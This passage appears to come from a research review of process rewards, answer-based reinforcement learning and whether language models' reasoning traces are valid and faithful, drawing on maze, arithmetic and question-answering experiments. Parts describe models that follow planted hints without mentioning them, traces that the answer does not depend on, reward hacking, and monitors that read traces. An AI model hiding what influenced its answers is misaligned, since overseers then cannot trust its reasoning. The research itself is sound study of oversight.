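Correctness scores don't cancel out when added up either, so a valid trace can score higher than an invalid one with the same answer. But adding them up also rewards padding, since ten trivial true statements score higher than one useful step. Using the lowest step score instead, as Wang and colleagues do when ranking solutions, removes that incentive.

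Some training algorithms also disrupt the cancellation of progress scores, including the version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average from each step's score. If a group contains a three-step trace and a six-step trace, each with total progress of 0.7, the average is about 0.16 per step. Before scaling, the short trace's total becomes +0.23 and the long one's becomes −0.23. The algorithm then rewards the short trace over the long one because it has fewer steps, regardless of whether its reasoning is valid.

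### What the advantage theorem proves

Jia and colleagues prove that progress scores keep the same best strategy whichever model supplies the continuations. Setlur and colleagues call that model the *prover*. The core of the proof is an identity:

expected total progress = trained model's expected reward − prover's expected reward.

The prover's expected reward is a constant, so whatever maximises total progress also maximises the original reward. In practice a PRM only estimates progress, but the theorem bounds the resulting loss if the estimates are accurate on average over data that cover the states and actions a trained model might use.

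They also show that using success probability as a step reward can lead the learner to choose the worse branch. In their example, the learner first chooses between two branches. The best final move earns 1 on the left branch and 2/3 on the right, so the learner should go left. The prover plays badly after the first choice, earning 0 on the left and 1/2 on the right, and these become the success scores for that choice. Adding the score for the best final move gives 0 + 1 = 1 on the left and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 on the right, so the learner goes right and loses 1/3 of the achievable reward. With progress scores, the totals are 1 on the left and 2/3 on the right, so the learner goes left.

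Jia and colleagues conclude that any model's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward, where "optimal" is judged by the original reward. If that reward checks only answers, a model that always simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s scores the same as one that always divides the top and bottom by 16, because both get 1/4. This holds even if the advantages come from a prover model that reasons flawlessly, because the prover's performance shifts both models' expected total scores by the same constant.

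The prover can change the speed of learning. Setlur and colleagues show that if the model in training serves as its own prover, the updates are equivalent to training on answers alone. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds, so progress measured with either barely distinguishes the steps that helped. They recommend a prover of intermediate strength, such as one that makes K attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and a correct attempt is always chosen when there is one, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For a step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, progress is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.42 with four and only 0.03 with 32. Setlur and colleagues report that adding progress scores to outcome rewards made training five to six times more sample-efficient.

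A faster route to right answers may include invalid steps. The theorem concerns total progress over a trace, but the algorithm of Setlur and colleagues credits each step only with its own progress, not that of later steps. In the example with equal totals, the algorithm would give the invalid opening a bonus of 0.5 and the valid opening 0.2, before weighting. Setlur and colleagues accept this kind of result, arguing that a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. They disagree with Zhang and colleagues largely because they want the score to produce more right answers, while Zhang and colleagues want it to find mistakes.

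### Which scores add information about validity

Success probability, progress and ideal implicit rewards all depend on a model's behaviour and a check of its final answers. If two steps from the same point lead to right answers equally often, all three score them equally. These scores help a model learn from final answers by showing where in a trace the chance of success changed, but they include no separate check of whether the step is valid. Correctness labels include such a check, made by a person, a program or another model.

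A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels can still learn something about validity from many different questions. Cancelling the 3s in 13/39 gives a wrong answer, so most continuations fail and the label is close to 0. After seeing many such fractions, a PRM might give digit-cancelling a low score even on 16/64. This depends on valid steps leading to right answers more often than invalid ones, which is the condition Wen and colleagues needed for outcome rewards, applied to single steps. It also depends on the PRM not fitting its labels too closely, because with enough examples of 16/64, training would push the score for the cancellation up towards 0.98.

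Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by training only on solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge agree on the location of the error. This filter would remove trace B, because the Monte Carlo labels mark no step as wrong, while a competent judge would reject the cancellation. The PRM would then not learn from this example whether cancelling digits is correct. Teaching it to reject invalid steps that lead to right answers requires examples of such steps, labelled by validity.

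## Experiments in which every reasoning step can be checked by machine

It is hard to judge whether a reasoning step is valid when it is written in ordinary prose. A few research groups avoid this difficulty by using problems whose correct steps a program can generate. They train a small model from scratch on these problems, with the generated traces and answers, and then have it write its own traces for new problems. A second program checks every step. Because the researchers control all the training data, they can also corrupt the traces and see how the answers change. The checker can determine exactly whether each step is valid, but it checks only the text, so it cannot distinguish trace C from trace A.

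### Search traces in mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. Each open cell has a score

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A* repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest score to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it reads off the path. The trace records each of these operations with the cell's coordinates and its values of g and h.

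The checker replays the operations in order. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, closes a cell that is not on the open list, or ends with a plan other than the one its search implies. It does not require the search or the path to be optimal.

The models used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, but started from random weights and had a smaller vocabulary. One model trained on 500,000 mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. It found a correct plan for 79.9% of new mazes of that type, and 97.7% of those plans came with a valid trace. Another trained on "Searchformer-style" mazes, which have randomly placed walls and can contain loops. It found a correct plan for 56.2% of such mazes, and 81.1% of those plans came with a valid trace.

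Some gap is expected because a single error invalidates a trace that may be thousands of tokens long, but the gap grew faster than length alone would explain. In a separate run on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, 87.9% of correct plans for new mazes in that range had valid traces. For mazes needing traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% did. If errors were equally likely at every point in a trace, the figure would have dropped to about 78%.

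Valmeekam and colleagues then gave each training maze the trace of a different maze while keeping its own correct plan. These swapped traces look like A* searches but carry no information about the maze they are paired with. Models trained this way never wrote a valid trace, yet they did as well as the normal models or better. On Wilson mazes, the swapped-trace model found 83.3% of plans, against 79.9% for the normal model and 10.0% for a model trained on plans alone. On Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped-trace model found 89.1% and the normal model 56.2%. A second pair of runs from different starting weights showed a similar advantage.

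Mixing correct and swapped traces was worse than using either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that it matters more that traces are consistent than that they are meaningful. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) offers some support from another path-finding task, where traces without systematic structure were harder to predict and led to worse generalisation.

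The benefit of swapped traces largely disappeared in a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Wilson mazes and tested it on mazes with long corridors, which were not in the fine-tuning data. It solved 99.3% of them after training on correct traces, 78.2% after plans alone and 76.6% after swapped traces. They call the results largely consistent with their main finding, but on four of the five maze types, training on swapped traces did slightly or much worse than training on plans alone. They also note that Qwen may have seen maze problems in pretraining.

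### Answer rewards in the maze models

Valmeekam and colleagues trained several of these models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes. The table shows each model's results on the type of maze it trained on. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of all mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace.

| Starting model | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans | Both |
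|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% | 78% → 88% |
| Wilson, a quarter swapped | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% | 55% → 76% |
| Wilson, half swapped | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% | 50% → 65% |
| Wilson, three-quarters swapped | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% | 18% → 12% |
| Wilson, all swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 46% → 39% |

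Accuracy rose in every run, while validity rose in some and fell in others. The all-swapped model had no valid traces for GRPO to reinforce, so it is unsurprising that it had none afterwards. The Searchformer-style result is harder to reconcile with the theorem of Wen and colleagues, under which GRPO favours valid traces if they lead to correct answers more often than invalid ones do. Before GRPO, roughly 97% of this model's valid traces led to correct plans, compared with 10% of its invalid ones, averaged over five types of maze. This met the theorem's condition by a wide margin, yet the share of valid traces fell from 40% to 33%.

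But the theorem covers one question at a time, not how one set of parameters changes in response to thousands of questions. Malformed traces, at first the most common failure, fell from 31% to 22% of outputs, while traces whose first error was closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. GRPO may therefore have removed mistakes that spoil the plan while leaving bookkeeping mistakes that don't.

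A reward for checked steps would penalise both kinds. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that such rewards reduced reward hacking in 100-million-parameter models trained on checkable arithmetic problems.

### Grade-school mathematics

Maze traces record a search, including dead ends and backtracking, whereas each line of a mathematical trace should follow from earlier ones, as in a proof. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on iGSM, a generator of synthetic school word problems by Ye and colleagues. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. A valid trace calculates 3 + 18 = 21 manatees using the number of ilea, not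 another quantity that happens to equal 18. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 22.

The generator records which quantities each calculation depends on. The checker tests whether the trace is readable, defines its symbols before using them, and ends with the quantity in the question. It also tests whether each step uses the right inputs and whether the arithmetic is correct. It does not check how a step combines its inputs, so a few traces with wrong answers pass.

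Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Every trace in the main model's training data was valid. The share of that model's correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, it answered 58.0% of problems correctly, but only 39.7% with a valid trace as well. Training for twice as long barely changed this.

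Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 51.2% failed only when the checker compared them with the problem's dependencies. Someone who read the trace without the problem would have found nothing wrong. Nearly all of these traces used a wrong input somewhere. In 234 traces, the wrong input happened to have the right value or give the same result. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Most of the remaining invalid traces had a part the checker could not read. Wrong steps often lead to correct answers by chance when there are only 23 possible numbers, so the 31.6% should not be taken as a typical rate for mathematics.

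Swapped traces had a very different effect here from their effect in mazes:

| Problems | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes | 79.9% | 83.3% | 10.0% |
| Mathematics, up to 15 operations | 100.0% | 81.7% | 87.6% |
| Mathematics, exactly 15 operations | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| Mathematics, 20 operations | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Mathematics, 23 operations | 58.0% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

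The swapped-trace model, whose every trace belongs to some other problem, got most of its 82% from short problems that a model can solve without writing anything down. It correctly answered nearly all problems with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with 15. Always answering 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero often carries through a chain of multiplications. A model with no traces did slightly better than the swapped-trace model at every level in the table.

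Puduppully and colleagues also randomly reordered the tokens in the first few sentences of each training trace. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences (21% of tokens, because of rounding up to whole sentences) did not lower accuracy. At 23 operations, accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 58.0% with clean traces, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by ten points. Scrambling the first 30% of sentences (29% of tokens) cut accuracy at 20 operations from 83.3% to 43.5%, still well above the 18.0% of the model trained without traces.

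None of the scrambled-trace models wrote a valid trace. But the scrambled part still contained the names and numbers, and the steps after it were well formed. A trace can therefore help a model even when it is not a valid derivation. The swapped traces lacked those names and numbers and were useless on long problems.

### Why did swapped traces help in mazes?

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tests of generalisation made different demands. The unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, while the harder mathematics problems required longer chains of calculations. To solve the harder problems, a model has to write down intermediate results it can use, and a trace from another problem doesn't contain usable results. Puduppully and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens nearly matched chain of thought on a task that splits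 into parallel parts, but did not seem to replace step-by-step reasoning.

This accounts for the collapse on long mathematics problems, but not for why swapped traces were much better than no traces on familiar mazes and slightly worse on familiar mathematics problems. The form of the answer may also contribute to this difference. A maze plan lists every move, so a model can work through the maze while it writes the plan, but the answer in iGSM is a single number. Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after training on plans alone, so the search trace isn't essential. The small models failed to learn this from plans alone, and irrelevant traces may have given them extra computation or made training easier. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Testing swapped-trace models on mazes that need much longer searches would help, but Valmeekam and colleagues report their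 length test only for models trained on correct traces.

### Question answering with pretrained models

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. Each trace has two checkable parts, the type of question and the relevant facts. For the incorrect traces, they chose a wrong type and irrelevant facts but kept the correct answer. The table shows final accuracy on the datasets CoTemp (events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reasoning exercises).

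| Model and dataset | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 39.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.7% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |

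Training on incorrect traces produced better results than training on correct ones only on CoTemp, and only in the two smaller models. In five of the seven rows, training without traces did better than training on correct ones, which suggests that these questions rarely require written reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues think the models learned the format of the incorrect traces and ignored their content. That is plausible when the answer is in the passage, but it reveals little about problems where a model must build on its own intermediate results.

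They also tested whether correct traces and correct answers went together in models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant association and concluded that the two are independent. A non-significant result doesn't establish independence, and models trained to write incorrect traces are an odd choice for testing it.

### Should people read traces as thoughts?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), from the Arizona State University group behind the maze and question-answering studies, argue in *Position* that people should not use how sensible a trace seems to judge how the model reached its answer or whether to trust that answer. They accept that writing a trace often improves the answer, and that a trace may sometimes make sense to a reader. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that raises the chance of a correct answer, which it could do without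 meaning anything to a person. They advise anyone who needs to trust an answer to check the answer itself.

As part of their case, they report an experiment in which people who saw a trace or a summary of one became more likely to accept wrong answers. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, 100 participants rated DeepSeek-R1's long traces as the hardest to follow. Yet fine-tuning on those traces gave the highest accuracy in most models, while fine-tuning on the most readable traces gave the lowest.

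Puduppully and colleagues warn against inferring too much from tidy reasoning. Ye and colleagues had noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. But all the training traces also calculated only the necessary quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything, it did the same. When they changed the question at the end of a problem, the model trained on the usual traces sometimes continued towards the original answer, and 89% to 97% of its unnecessary calculations were steps towards that answer.

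The swapped-trace experiments show that a model can learn to do well while writing irrelevant traces, but not that a model trained on relevant traces ignores them. They are therefore weaker support for the position than they first appear. On the longer mathematics problems, removing the relevant content took away nearly all the benefit.

Papers also disagree about what trace length reflects. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) argues that it reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how hard the problem is. In the maze experiments, a model trained on Wilson mazes wrote longer traces for harder mazes of the same type, but its trace length did not correlate with difficulty on Searchformer-style mazes. Given 100 grids without walls, it solved only five and often wrote until it ran out of space. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) replies with evidence from large reasoning models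 doing arithmetic. These models write longer traces when a sum involves carrying, and how much longer depends on how the problem is presented. Human effort varies in a similar way, and larger models match the human pattern more closely. This makes it harder to dismiss trace length as meaningless, though the paper acknowledges that it doesn't settle whether traces are faithful.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) tested faithfulness by changing what the model had written. They trained very small transformers on expressions of the form a × b − c, with all arithmetic modulo 97. The model writes one intermediate step, d − c, where d should equal a × b, and then the answer. They then replaced d with a random number. If the answer followed from the new d, the model was using its written step, but if it still matched the original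 expression, the model was ignoring that step.

Models trained on error-free examples used the written step, even though ignoring it would have given the same answers throughout training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since subtracting c from d takes one operation and starting again from the question takes two. The preference grew stronger when the calculation saved by using the step was made harder, and weaker when the training data contained errors. When 1% of questions and 10% of written steps contained errors, the model first learned to use the step and later to ignore it, but with those rates reversed, it kept using the step.

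This may explain the swapped-trace results. If the training traces contain no information about the problem, a model can only learn to answer from the question, so training leads it to disregard its trace. Partly swapped data may be worse because the model does not learn whether to rely on the question or the trace. At intermediate stages, Wang and colleagues' models came close to guessing when the question and the written step disagreed.

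Wang and colleagues trained these tiny models only to predict the next token and left RLVR for future work. The GRPO runs on mazes used an outcome reward but measured only validity, so neither experiment tests whether rewarding correct answers changes how much a model relies on the steps it writes.

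## Language models trained on answer rewards alone

Researchers study how answer rewards affect reasoning in ordinary prose by using human annotators, other language models, or tests that alter the trace. Most experiments measure either validity or faithfulness, and very few measure both.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

In their 2022 comparison, Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model in two ways on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One version learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right answer, then repeated the cycle. The other version learned to imitate solutions written by people that showed every step.

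The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the answer-trained model and 22.3% for the imitator. Among solutions with right answers, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's and 11.4% of the imitator's. These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed, but the answer-trained model does worse whether we count only the solutions that both annotators faulted (7.9% against 4.8%) or all those that either faulted (31.7% against 18.0%).

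Uesato and colleagues don't report how often steps were wrong before the training, so this result doesn't show that answer rewards made the reasoning less valid. In a more informative second run, they trained the imitator further on final answers alone. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of right answers with wrong steps went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which isn't a statistically significant change. Answer rewards didn't improve the reasoning the model had learned from people, but they didn't clearly damage it either.

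Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and used its scores to choose which solutions the main model should learn from. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though nobody had labelled the steps for this reward model. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that correct steps were easier for the model to recognise than correct answers. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

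### Valid traces in mathematics

Wen and colleagues tested their theorem, that GRPO favours valid traces, while addressing a dispute about what RLVR achieves. Yue and colleagues had found that a model trained with RLVR beats its base model when each gets one attempt per question, but that the base model catches up and often overtakes it when each gets many. The usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Wen and colleagues object that more attempts also give the base model more chances to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and the trace is valid.

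Suppose a model writes G responses to a question, of which R have the right answer and V have both the right answer and a valid trace. Then

Pass@K = 1 − (G − R choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − V choose K) / (G choose K).

With 16 responses, four right answers and one valid trace among them, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it using RLVR. The trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at every K up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, since the base model could already produce a valid solution within a few tries. There was no gain on Minerva, where many problems are about physics and have free-form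 answers, whereas the RLVR training had used only maths problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters check each trace several times, and they counted the verdicts in three ways, requiring one, most or all of them to be favourable. The trained model scored well even under the strictest rule, and the researchers confirmed some verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. If the judge sometimes passes bad traces, the measured gap between the models is probably too small, because the base model has more bad traces behind its right answers. Wrongly rejecting good traces would matter more, because a trace has to be complete to count as valid, and the trained model may have gained partly by writing out steps that the base model left implicit.

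Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves and found that the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps, on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. An outcome reward can do little to remove these flaws once every response in a group has the right answer.

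In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) found a less even improvement in a much smaller model, Llama3 1B. They trained it on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, using a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of the scores. They tested it on AQuA and on multiple-choice versions of two other datasets, and a language model judged the traces.

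| Test questions | Right answers | Valid traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 41.9% → 58.9% | 47.0% → 63.7% |
| MATH | 45.1% → 62.5% | 45.7% → 46.3% |
| GSM8K | 55.6% → 77.4% | 66.0% → 71.2% |

On MATH, the model's accuracy rose 17 points, but the proportion of its right answers that had valid reasoning hardly changed, so right answers with invalid reasoning also became more common.

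### Questions the model cannot solve

Schumann and Riezler found that many of the invalid traces came from questions that were too hard for the model. They had it answer each question 32 times and estimated the probability that its true success rate was better than guessing. For a question with five options, that probability was about 8% if the model answered correctly three times and 95% if it did so ten times. The estimate closely matched how often the model wrote at least one valid trace for such questions. When a model can't solve a question, its occasional right answers are mostly luck, and the reasoning that precedes them is mostly wrong.

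GRPO gives these lucky answers its largest advantages, so Schumann and Riezler multiplied each advantage by the probability that the model could solve the question. This change, which still uses only final answers, raised the share of valid traces from 63.7% to 65.0% on AQuA, from 46.3% to 50.0% on MATH and from 71.2% to 73.5% on GSM8K. The gains are modest, but they show that answer checks contain some information about validity that ordinary GRPO doesn't use.

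*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern over the course of training. GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind correct answers and gave lower scores on questions that the model being trained had rarely solved at the start. On questions that the model did not learn through RLVR, the reasoning stayed poor throughout training, even in responses that earned the full reward.

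Outside mathematics, the results are worse. *FaithRL* (2026) compared each sentence of a model's reasoning with a reference solution, on questions that require combining several facts. At the start, 51.4% of the model's steps matched, and standard GRPO did not meaningfully improve that share. In small models that answer questions about a supplied text, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that GRPO increased made-up claims in traces with correct answers. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that, in models that take images as well as text, the share of responses whose trace was correct and agreed with the answer often fell as training went on. All three papers call the property they measured "faithfulness", but they checked the written steps against a reference, a source or the answer, which is much closer to validity. None tested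 whether the model used those steps.

A likely reason for the difference is that most mistakes in a long maths derivation make the final numerical answer wrong, so the model loses the reward. But a model can often pick the right name out of a passage, or recognise an object in a picture, whatever reasoning it writes first.

### Whether the model uses its trace

Yu and colleagues measured dependence on the trace instead of validity. For a question q and a trace t of T tokens, let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer y when it has to answer after the first k tokens. The trace's causal importance is

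CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, "y" and "not y".

For sufficiency, t′ is the trace without its stated answer, and the second model is GPT-4o mini:

SR = 1 if the second model gives the same answer from t′ alone as from q and t′ together, otherwise 0.

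They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. The tasks include geometry, small sudokus, counting bits and rotating a grid of numbers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. The results show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that the trace matters, but they don't show that RLVR generally makes traces less important, because neither measure fell on a majority of tasks.

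If the model's traces on a task were important or sufficient before training, they tended to remain so afterward, with a rank correlation between initial and final values of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. In geometry, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross. But on a task that required a series of changes to a matrix, its traces shrank to vague plans or restatements of the instructions, even as its accuracy improved.

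Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer immediately, without a trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with traces, and the version that wrote traces was 5 points less accurate on average. An outcome reward seems to provide no incentive for the model to rely on its trace in these tasks. On the other tasks, the version with traces was 18 points more accurate.

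This second experiment is important because CIR can be low even when a model uses its trace. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3 until the decisive step and 1 afterwards. With logarithms to base 2, each token before that step adds about 0.49 to the sum. If the step comes 80% of the way through, CIR is 0.39. If it comes 10% of the way through and the model spends the rest of the trace checking its work, CIR is only 0.05. High values are open to a different objection. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRoS* that cutting a trace also removes information, so the answer might change because the model is sensitive to missing text, not because it was following the reasoning. Training without a trace avoids both problems because it directly tests whether having one helps.

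Written reasoning may still be useful on those tasks. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and collected traces for them from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained the small model to imitate these traces, without showing it the answers in the answer field, and then ran RLVR as before.

| Expert traces before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
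| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Written reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but from answer rewards alone the model had learned only what it could do without a useful trace. A handful of expert traces was enough to change what RLVR then reinforced.

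Wen and colleagues' findings concern whether traces are valid, and Yu and colleagues' concern how important traces are to the answer, so the findings are compatible even though they look opposed. RLVR could make traces more valid and less important at the same time. The judge that Wen and colleagues used would pass trace C because its derivation is valid, even though the model never used it. Trace B could have a high CIR because the model relied on its invalid step.

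The two papers also use different tasks. A model is unlikely to solve an AIME problem without writing anything down, so an outcome reward on such problems favours traces that help the model reach the answer. Several of the tasks on which Yu and colleagues found low CIR involve short manipulations that a model can learn to do internally. CIR sometimes rose on the maths-like tasks in their collection, such as geometry and arithmetic puzzles. Taking both measurements on the same responses would be useful, but neither paper's main experiments do so.

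### What models admit to using

Tests with planted hints measure completeness, which is whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports training a model on arithmetic questions with hints, 75% of which were correct. A model that always follows the hint gets about 75% of the answers right without doing any arithmetic. With an ordinary outcome reward, the model's accuracy levelled off at about 75%. It increasingly followed wrong hints during training but seldom mentioned them. The reward encouraged following the hints and was the same whether or not the model mentioned them.

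*CRoS* tested Gemma-3-4B with four kinds of hint on 27 sets of puzzles and looked only at cases where the hint changed the answer. Neither the original model nor the version trained on outcome rewards acknowledged the hint in more than 20.2% of these cases.

Other researchers have found that outcome training makes traces more revealing even when the reward doesn't target this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, credit the observation to Chen, Benton and colleagues and to Guan and colleagues, who saw early improvement that later stalled or reversed. To study it systematically, Xiong and colleagues trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps with rewards for accuracy and format only. They planted hints in test questions and had another model, the monitor, read the traces for signs that the hints had influenced the model being tested. The score is the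 share of influenced cases that the monitor caught multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it cleared, so a monitor that decided by coin toss would score 0.25.

The best score in the first 300 steps was between 0.06 and 0.17 higher than at the start, depending on the training data. Later steps added at most 0.09, and with maths data the score fell by 0.04. The early gains are somewhat overstated, because the highest of several noisy measurements will usually exceed the starting value even if nothing has changed. Training on instructions with explicit requirements helped most, while training one of the models on science questions made its traces less revealing on code questions. Better task performance did not reliably come with a better score.

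Xiong and colleagues link the gains to the models giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt, which contained the hint. The gains did not come from the answer depending more on the trace. They are therefore gains in completeness, and they are compatible with the low CIR that Yu and colleagues found. For a supervisor looking for a particular kind of influence, completeness may be more useful than a strong dependence of the answer on the trace.

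### Random and wrong rewards

All these experiments compare a model before and after training, but the reward does not always explain the difference, as Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, some of which were unrelated to correctness. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

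| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss go to right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the theory of Wen and colleagues gives no reason to expect improvement. Rewarding wrong answers should make a model worse. Llama and OLMo models came closer to these expectations, and mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward was uninformative.

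Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. In a later version of the paper, they attribute the change to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% would have a ceiling of 108%, which it can never reach. Random increases and decreases in probability therefore don't cancel out, and the model's existing habits get stronger.

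Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest instead that Qwen had already seen the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They also found that the standard chat formatting had greatly lowered the model's score before training, so much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 was recovery from that low start.

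Memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2 saved at successive points in its original training and trained them on synthetic problems with either correct or random rewards. Early versions learned little even from correct rewards. Later ones learned from correct rewards only, and versions from the final stage sometimes improved a great deal with random ones. In one comparison, two versions trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. The earlier version never got above 9.5%, while the later one rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs, but gained only 4.5 points on average.

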